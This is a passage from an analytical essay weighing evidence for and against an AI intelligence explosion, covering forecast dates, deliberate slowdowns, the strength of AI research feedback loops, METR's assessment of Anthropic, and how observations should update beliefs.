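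These routes can change a forecast as much as the explosion does. In the original example, automation has a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Suppose it has a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and that the lag to superintelligence without an explosion is two years instead of five. The path without an explosion then adds 0.5 × 35%, or 17.5 points, which raises the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2029 from 27.5% to 45%.

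Greenblatt and Mallen thought it about 75% likely that developers could reach such AI without multiplying chip production, provided that AI surpasses top experts before 2040. Greenblatt put the chance that a software explosion is possible at roughly 50%. If both estimates are right, at least a third of the 75% must come from the other routes. One commenter on the post thought even this was too high. He argued that AI has improved because developers added chips, spent more and improved algorithms together, and he saw no reason for algorithms to start improving faster than the other two grow at that stage.

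### What a deliberate slowdown does to the dates

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The group had left this unclear for some time. It acknowledges in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for government action and other causes of slowdown, while some of the forecasters were leaving these out. Since August, all of them have forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technology permits.

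To estimate what will actually happen, a reader has to include the chance of a slowdown. Suppose TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows down, and there is a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Lifland and colleagues are calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they got one and 2027 passed without an SAR, their forecast would not have failed, because it assumes no slowdown.

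The delay a slowdown causes depends on its form. Stopping all work for six months delays superintelligence by six months, whenever the stop occurs. Halving the pace of progress doubles the remaining time, so a one-year lag becomes two years and a five-year lag becomes ten. If only work on new algorithms paused, chips would keep accumulating, and research could go faster than before once it resumed.

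Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He wants the pause early because one in the middle of an explosion may not work. In remarks quoted by thezvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he expects that very powerful systems held back for safety reasons would have a good chance of leaking or being stolen. On this argument, a company that counts on slowing down later needs better security first. He also doubts that companies' risk assessments are mature enough to show when things start to go wrong.

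### What a short lag leaves time for

METR's researchers needed eleven weeks to assess how fast Anthropic was progressing. A five-year lag between automation and superintelligence would leave time for more than twenty consecutive assessments of that length, and a one-year lag would leave time for four. Models would also change more during each assessment. If progress were five times faster, they would change as much in eleven weeks as they used to in about a year, and the results would describe systems that the company had already replaced.

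Safety tests inside a company come under the same time pressure. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each faster round of development leaves less time to check a new model before it helps build the next. If a company insisted on a fixed testing period, the tests would take up a growing share of each round, and a competitor that skipped them would pull further ahead.

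AI could also help with the preparation. If it speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, a one-year lag might contain several years' worth of each. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that this help won't be enough. They expect AI to bring a century of technological progress within a few years, and with it new weapons, new ways to seize power, and questions about the rights of digital beings. Some of these problems would arrive before AI was good enough to solve them. Some chances to act would also close early, for instance once a small group had used AI to take control of a state.

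thezvi draws a practical conclusion from the spread of dates. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it has no fallback for a longer wait. In the worked example, a government that prepared only for superintelligence by the end of 2029 would be wrong nearly three times out of four, and one that ruled it out would be wrong the rest of the time.

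## What today's pace of progress shows about a later explosion

AI companies already use AI throughout their research, and no intelligence explosion has followed. Critics take this as evidence against a later one. If AI that writes most of the code has only about doubled the pace of progress, they see little reason to expect a runaway process once AI does the rest. Proponents answer that the hypothesis is about full automation, and that the lack of an explosion so far doesn't refute it because people still do essential parts of the research.

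The proponents are right as a matter of logic. But laboratories already run a version of the feedback loop with people in it, and critics can point to how weak it is. If it is far too weak to produce an explosion, proponents have to explain what will strengthen it.

Critics often make the separate claim that AI is much further from automating research than benchmarks suggest. If they are right, any explosion is further off, but that isn't evidence about whether automation would lead to one.

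### How strong the loop is today

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam has argued both points in a series of essays. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to become roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. He says he could well be wrong.

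On the simplest reading of his estimate, an improvement to AI currently leads, through better research, to a further improvement a tenth to a fifth as large, which has the same proportional effect in turn, and so on. At a fifth, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25, so the loop adds 25% to the original improvement and then dies out. At a tenth, it adds 11%. At nine tenths, the total would be 10, and at 1 it would grow without limit.

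Cunningham and colleagues also found the loop too weak, but their figures of 9% and 15% imply that it falls short by a factor of only about 1.7. The two estimates of the shortfall differ by a factor of three to six, so neither is precise enough to establish how far away the threshold is.

Proponents can reply that the loop is weak because people still do some of the research. If AI again works 100 times faster than people, the formula for partial automation implies that making AI 1% faster speeds up research by only 0.08% when AI does 90% of the work, but by 1% when it does all of it. Automating the last tenth of the work therefore makes the loop twelve times stronger, a larger increase than Naam's estimate requires.

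This reply depends on human bottlenecks being severe. If laboratories can easily replace scarce human work with more AI work, as in the Cobb–Douglas version of the formula, the two figures are 0.9% and 1%. Automating the last tenth of the tasks then adds almost nothing, so a feedback loop that is weak at 90% automation would still be weak at 100%. Proponents who explain today's modest feedback by bottlenecks must therefore accept that a few tasks that are hard to automate could delay an explosion for a long time.

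In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, published in October, Naam argues that bottlenecks are only part of the problem, because research has diminishing returns whether people or AI systems do it. He also questions the value of a workforce of copies. In the experiments he reviews, running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. Many models of the intelligence explosion assume much larger gains from adding agents.

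These results support Trammell's worry about working in parallel, but they cover only part of the question. Naam compares models and experiments at 100 agents, then extrapolates ten-million-fold to a billion. He also considers only copies of today's models, whereas in an explosion each generation of copies would be more capable than the last. There is at least one counterexample, since many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Naam accepts that he has less experimental data than he would like.

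Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts a similar outcome for a different reason. It says AI models will become central to AI development, but predicts that friction will grow with scale, so adding agents and computing power will produce more and more repeated and wasted work. It cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that progress towards understanding intelligence makes further progress harder.

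According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has taken more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This suggests that recent acceleration relied on growing budgets. An explosion on fixed hardware would have to happen without that growth, though the finding alone does not rule one out.

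### Benchmarks and real research tasks

Second, Naam compares AI's performance on benchmarks with its performance inside AI companies. In OpenAI's data from January to July 2026, its models succeeded without help on only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. He contrasts this with METR's time horizon, which by a rule of thumb doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That would give GPT-5.6 Sol an 80% horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long.

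Naam found a larger gap when he returned to the subject in November. *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, and the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high. He says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the benchmarks implied.

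Part of this gap comes from different ways of timing people. METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applied, the 33-fold gap at OpenAI would shrink to about threefold. At a doubling every four months, AI would close a threefold gap in six to seven months and a 33-fold gap in about 20. The growth rate on real tasks therefore matters more than the size of the gap, and the finding that this rate is slower is the more serious part of Naam's argument.

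However, four months is a short time to measure a growth rate, and the choice of success rate makes a large difference. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so the same agents can have an 80% horizon of minutes and a roughly 50% horizon of hours. A fully automated laboratory would need the higher reliability, or an efficient way for AI to detect its own failures. The mix of tasks may also have changed. If researchers hand over harder work as the models improve, success rates for tasks of a given length rise more slowly than the models' ability.

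Naam gives strong evidence of how far AI research is from full automation, but much weaker evidence of what automation would lead to. An agent that fails at one in five 15-minute tasks cannot run a laboratory, but we can't infer from its failures how fast research would go once a better agent could.

It also does not conflict with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. Most of that speed-up came from AI assisting people. Anthropic's chart, as Naam describes it, has AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none of them autonomously. Because people still take part in all of those tasks, the chart is not evidence of 90% automation without an explosion.

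### Normal technology and poor generalisation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate stages, each with its own limits on speed. Companies have to learn where AI fails, reorganise their work around it and satisfy regulators, and much of the necessary knowledge comes only from using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks because, for example, passing a law exam involves little of a lawyer's daily work.

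Most of this concerns the world outside the laboratory, so they could be right about the economy even if AI research accelerated sharply. Their argument bears on the intelligence explosion where AI needs outside experience to improve. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that it does, because nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and only slow interaction with the real world supplies them. If so, an automated laboratory would improve quickly at AI research but learn everything else only as fast as it could get real-world experience. Proponents of an explosion reply that better algorithms could learn from much less experience, which is possible but unproven.

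Hanania observes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer to look at market indicators, while those who expect it to save or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. But market indicators are ambiguous too. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth in the total can speed up even if no company grows faster than before, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total.

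Todd suggests watching the price of computing power as well. Renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost around $2 an hour, and he estimates that one chip could run about ten workers of GPT-5's ability. If AI could do everything a remote worker does, companies would bid far more for the chip, perhaps $50 an hour. Rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months. The price is a useful early sign because it depends on what buyers think AI labour is worth, though a chip shortage or a fashion for coding agents would also raise it.

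The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a more basic objection. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he argued that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, needs enormous amounts of data and copes badly with situations unlike those in its training. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* now looks mistaken if read as a forecast that progress would stop, but his narrower complaint about the method's weaknesses has held up better. Naam, who is far more impressed by current systems, also notes that they need much more data than people, struggle to learn from experience and fail at tasks people find easy.

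If Marcus is right, AI may automate the familiar parts of research and leave the new parts to people, and the laboratory would never reach full automation with its present methods. He is therefore disputing whether the condition of full automation will be met. A proponent could agree with him about present methods and still expect an explosion from a later kind of AI that generalises well.

### What METR's finding answers

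According to Noahpinion, Naam argued in September that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. Whether that was true depends on the starting date. Epoch AI's index of AI ability moved to a faster trend in early 2024, and Naam sees only a steady rise since then. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. But the cause was reasoning models, which developers introduced in 2024, before AI did much of the developers' research.

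A steady rise on this index still means rapid progress. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles with every five-point gain, a straight line on the index represents exponential growth in task length. An explosion would show up as a line that keeps getting steeper.

METR's assessment in November was the first good evidence of a steeper trend at a company that uses AI heavily. It weakens the claim that AI assistance makes no difference to overall progress. When Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend in the spring, Todd thought the best explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its competitors, or an unusually large increase in training compute. The assessment makes chance less likely, because later internal models stayed on the steeper trend, and METR rejects the training compute explanation.

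Catching up may still explain Anthropic's acceleration, and Naam thinks it accounts for much of it. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, reports two objections to the evidence from people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One is that METR's public report lacks rigour, largely because of Anthropic's redactions. The other is that spending on compute, which has grown even faster than Anthropic's capabilities, seems to be driving the gains.

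Laboratories use compute for experiments as well as for training, and METR's statement about training compute does not cover the experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, works out what this omission could mean. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their extra ideas. If labour and compute both double, progress doubles too. Doubling labour alone would make progress only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast, so the extra labour accounts for less than half of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50%, compared with METR's guess of about 80%.

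Whether to credit AI with the speedup from the extra compute is partly a matter of definition, because on his account the company bought that compute in response to help from AI. Someone asking whether AI sped up Anthropic could reasonably count both that speedup and AI's direct effect. Only the direct effect counts for an explosion on fixed hardware, since there would be no new chips to buy.

METR's finding also cannot show what happens after full automation, so critics who say that the returns to research will fall too quickly for an explosion can accept every figure in the assessment.

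### Can anything test the claim beforehand?

The intelligence explosion hypothesis can be partly tested before AI research is fully automated, because parts of its proposed mechanism operate well before then. Critics are right to complain if proponents offer no evidence except the explosion itself and dismiss every disappointing result by saying that full automation has not happened yet. The hypothesis would then look untestable until it was too late for a test to be useful.

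The physicists working on Fermi's uranium pile could tell how close it was to a self-sustaining reaction from the levels at which the neutron count settled. The sum used for Naam's estimate behaves similarly. Its total is 1.25 when the loop returns a fifth of each improvement, 2 when it returns half, and 10 when it returns nine tenths. If the loop gets stronger gradually, researchers should see its effects grow long before it can sustain itself.

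Observers would get much less warning if the feedback loop gained most of its strength from the last few tasks to be automated. This version of the claim is the hardest to test early, and it also best explains why today's evidence looks modest. A laboratory could partly get around this by fully automating a small piece of research. For example, it might let AI systems improve the training of a small language model on a fixed set of chips, with no human help, and see whether each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. A slowdown on one narrow problem would not settle the matter, because that problem may run out of improvements quickly, but slowdowns across many problems would be hard for proponents to explain away.

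The views already make different predictions for the period before full automation:

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion after a sharp threshold | Modest gains until AI does nearly everything, then a steep rise | Little or no speed-up when AI does 90% to 99% of the work |
| Explosion after gradual acceleration | Progress speeds up noticeably with each large increase in automation | A level pace while AI's share of the work goes from a quarter to three quarters |
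| Returns diminish too fast | Automation brings gains that fade unless spending keeps rising | Repeated acceleration with budgets and chips held fixed |
| Compute limits research | Researchers become far more productive, but progress gains little and experiments queue for chips | A large speed-up without more compute for experiments |
| AI is a normal technology | Benchmarks run far ahead of practical use, and people remain necessary for messy work | Companies in many industries quickly run whole departments without people |

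Such tests work only if both sides say in advance what share of the work AI must do, who will measure it, and what pace they expect. AI Futures Project has already changed its definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher once. It had reasons for the change, but a proponent who raised the threshold after every disappointment would make the hypothesis untestable in practice. Critics can protect their view in the same way, by calling each acceleration a temporary spurt or a company catching up.

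### How much an observation should change someone's mind

By Bayes' theorem, such observations support one view over another only to the extent that they are more likely under that view. If they are about equally likely under both, they give us almost no reason to favor either.

Both sides predicted that low levels of automation would have only a small effect on the pace of progress. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an older sceptical post, expected self-improvement to have minimal effect in the near term, arguing that companies would have hired more junior programmers if simple coding were holding them back. Todd, who takes an explosion seriously, calculated in spring 2026 that a 1.6-fold rise in researchers' productivity would make progress only about 1.2 times faster. In the AI Futures Project's default model, takeoff was then still about two years away.

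The table uses invented probabilities to show how three observations would change the estimate of someone who initially gives even odds to an explosion after full automation. "Flat" means less than 1.2 times the pace before AI began to help.

| Observation | Probability if an explosion would follow | Probability if none would follow | Her new estimate for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small speed-up when AI does a quarter of the work | 80% | 85% | 48% |
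| A flat pace when AI does 90% | 5% | 40% | 11% |
| A pace that is not flat when AI does 90% | 95% | 60% | 61% |

For the second row, her new estimate is 0.5 × 5% divided by (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40%), or 11%. The first observation barely changes her estimate, because everyone should expect a small effect at that level under the formula for partial automation.

At 90% automation, the same formula makes researchers nine times as productive. Even the cautious conversion from labour uplift to progress used earlier implies that AI as a whole would then improve about 1.5 times as fast. A flat pace would mean that the extra research labour was not turning into progress, which should greatly surprise someone who expected an explosion. Those who don't expect one would be less surprised, because some of them think limited compute will make extra labour nearly worthless. Others expect a one-off gain from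 automation, which is why the table gives 40% rather than a higher figure.

In a real test, the 90% would have to measure work that AI does without people, and the results would have to be corrected for any chip shortage or deliberate slowdown that could hide a speed-up. A flat pace would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, but a faster one would support it only moderately, because many sceptics expect that too.

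Proponents should apply the same reasoning to METR's result. Many of them took it as evidence that an explosion is near, but that would require both early automation and an explosion afterwards. Suppose that before the report someone gave early automation a 30% chance and an explosion a 50% chance, treating the two as independent. She then learns that progress at one company has doubled.

| Possible future | Before | Chance of seeing a doubling now | After |
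|---|---|---|---|
| Early automation, explosion | 15% | 44% | 35% |
| Early automation, no explosion | 15% | 36% | 28% |
| Late automation, explosion | 35% | 11% | 20% |
| Late automation, no explosion | 35% | 9% | 17% |

Her estimate of the chance of early automation rises from 30% to 63%, while her estimate of the chance that an explosion would follow rises only from 50% to 55%. The chance of both rises from 15% to 35%, almost entirely because she now thinks early automation is more likely.

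With the invented numbers, a doubling of the pace of research is four times as likely if full automation comes early as if it doesn't, because AI that already helps this much probably needs less improvement to automate the rest. The doubling is only slightly more likely if full automation would lead to an explosion than if it wouldn't, because AI could double the pace today and r could still be below 1 after full automation. A faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

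Someone who doubted an explosion mainly because of compute should update more on a doubling, which would be hard to achieve if extra labour were useless without more chips. How much more depends on whether Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also bought the extra chips.

### Whether an explosion has a starting moment

Some people in the industry say the process has already begun. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who thinks that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening", and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wrote in 2025 of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. The blog Noahpinion goes further and says not much has changed "since we entered the intelligence explosion". By Chan and colleagues' definition, nobody has entered one, because an explosion requires years of progress within months, and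 two years of progress in one year is too slow.

Recursive self-improvement has no obvious start date. In Hyperdimensional, Ball calls recursion weak when a technology is a key input into its own production, and he says the field has long used AI to improve AI. thezvi agrees that self-improvement doesn't start at a single moment, but he finds it useful to identify a point where it has begun in earnest. At that point, people are increasingly out of the loop and acceleration is likely to continue through what would once have been many years of progress. Because that continued acceleration is a forecast, observers could confirm the date only afterwards.

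If an intelligence explosion would begin over a period, the hypothesis is better stated as a series of conditional predictions than as a single one, with each giving the expected pace of research at a certain level of automation. For example, it might predict that research moves 1.2 times as fast as before when AI does a quarter of the work, twice as fast when AI does half, and five times as fast when AI does nine tenths. The conditions for the early predictions may already hold, so today's evidence can count against them.

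Proponents therefore have to say whether an explosion has already started or begins only at full automation. If they say it begins only at full automation, a modest pace today doesn't count against their claim, but they can't present METR's doubling as the explosion's first stage. If they say it has already started, the doubling supports their claim, but a levelling-off next year would count against it.

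Even a gradual process has one definite threshold, where the feedback loop becomes strong enough to sustain itself, but crossing it need not produce any visible change. Suppose each improvement leads to another that is 95% as large in one loop and 105% as large in a second. After two further rounds, the totals are 2.85 and 3.15 times the original improvement, too close to distinguish with the available benchmarks. Over many more rounds, the first total levels off at 20 times the original improvement, while the second keeps growing without limit.
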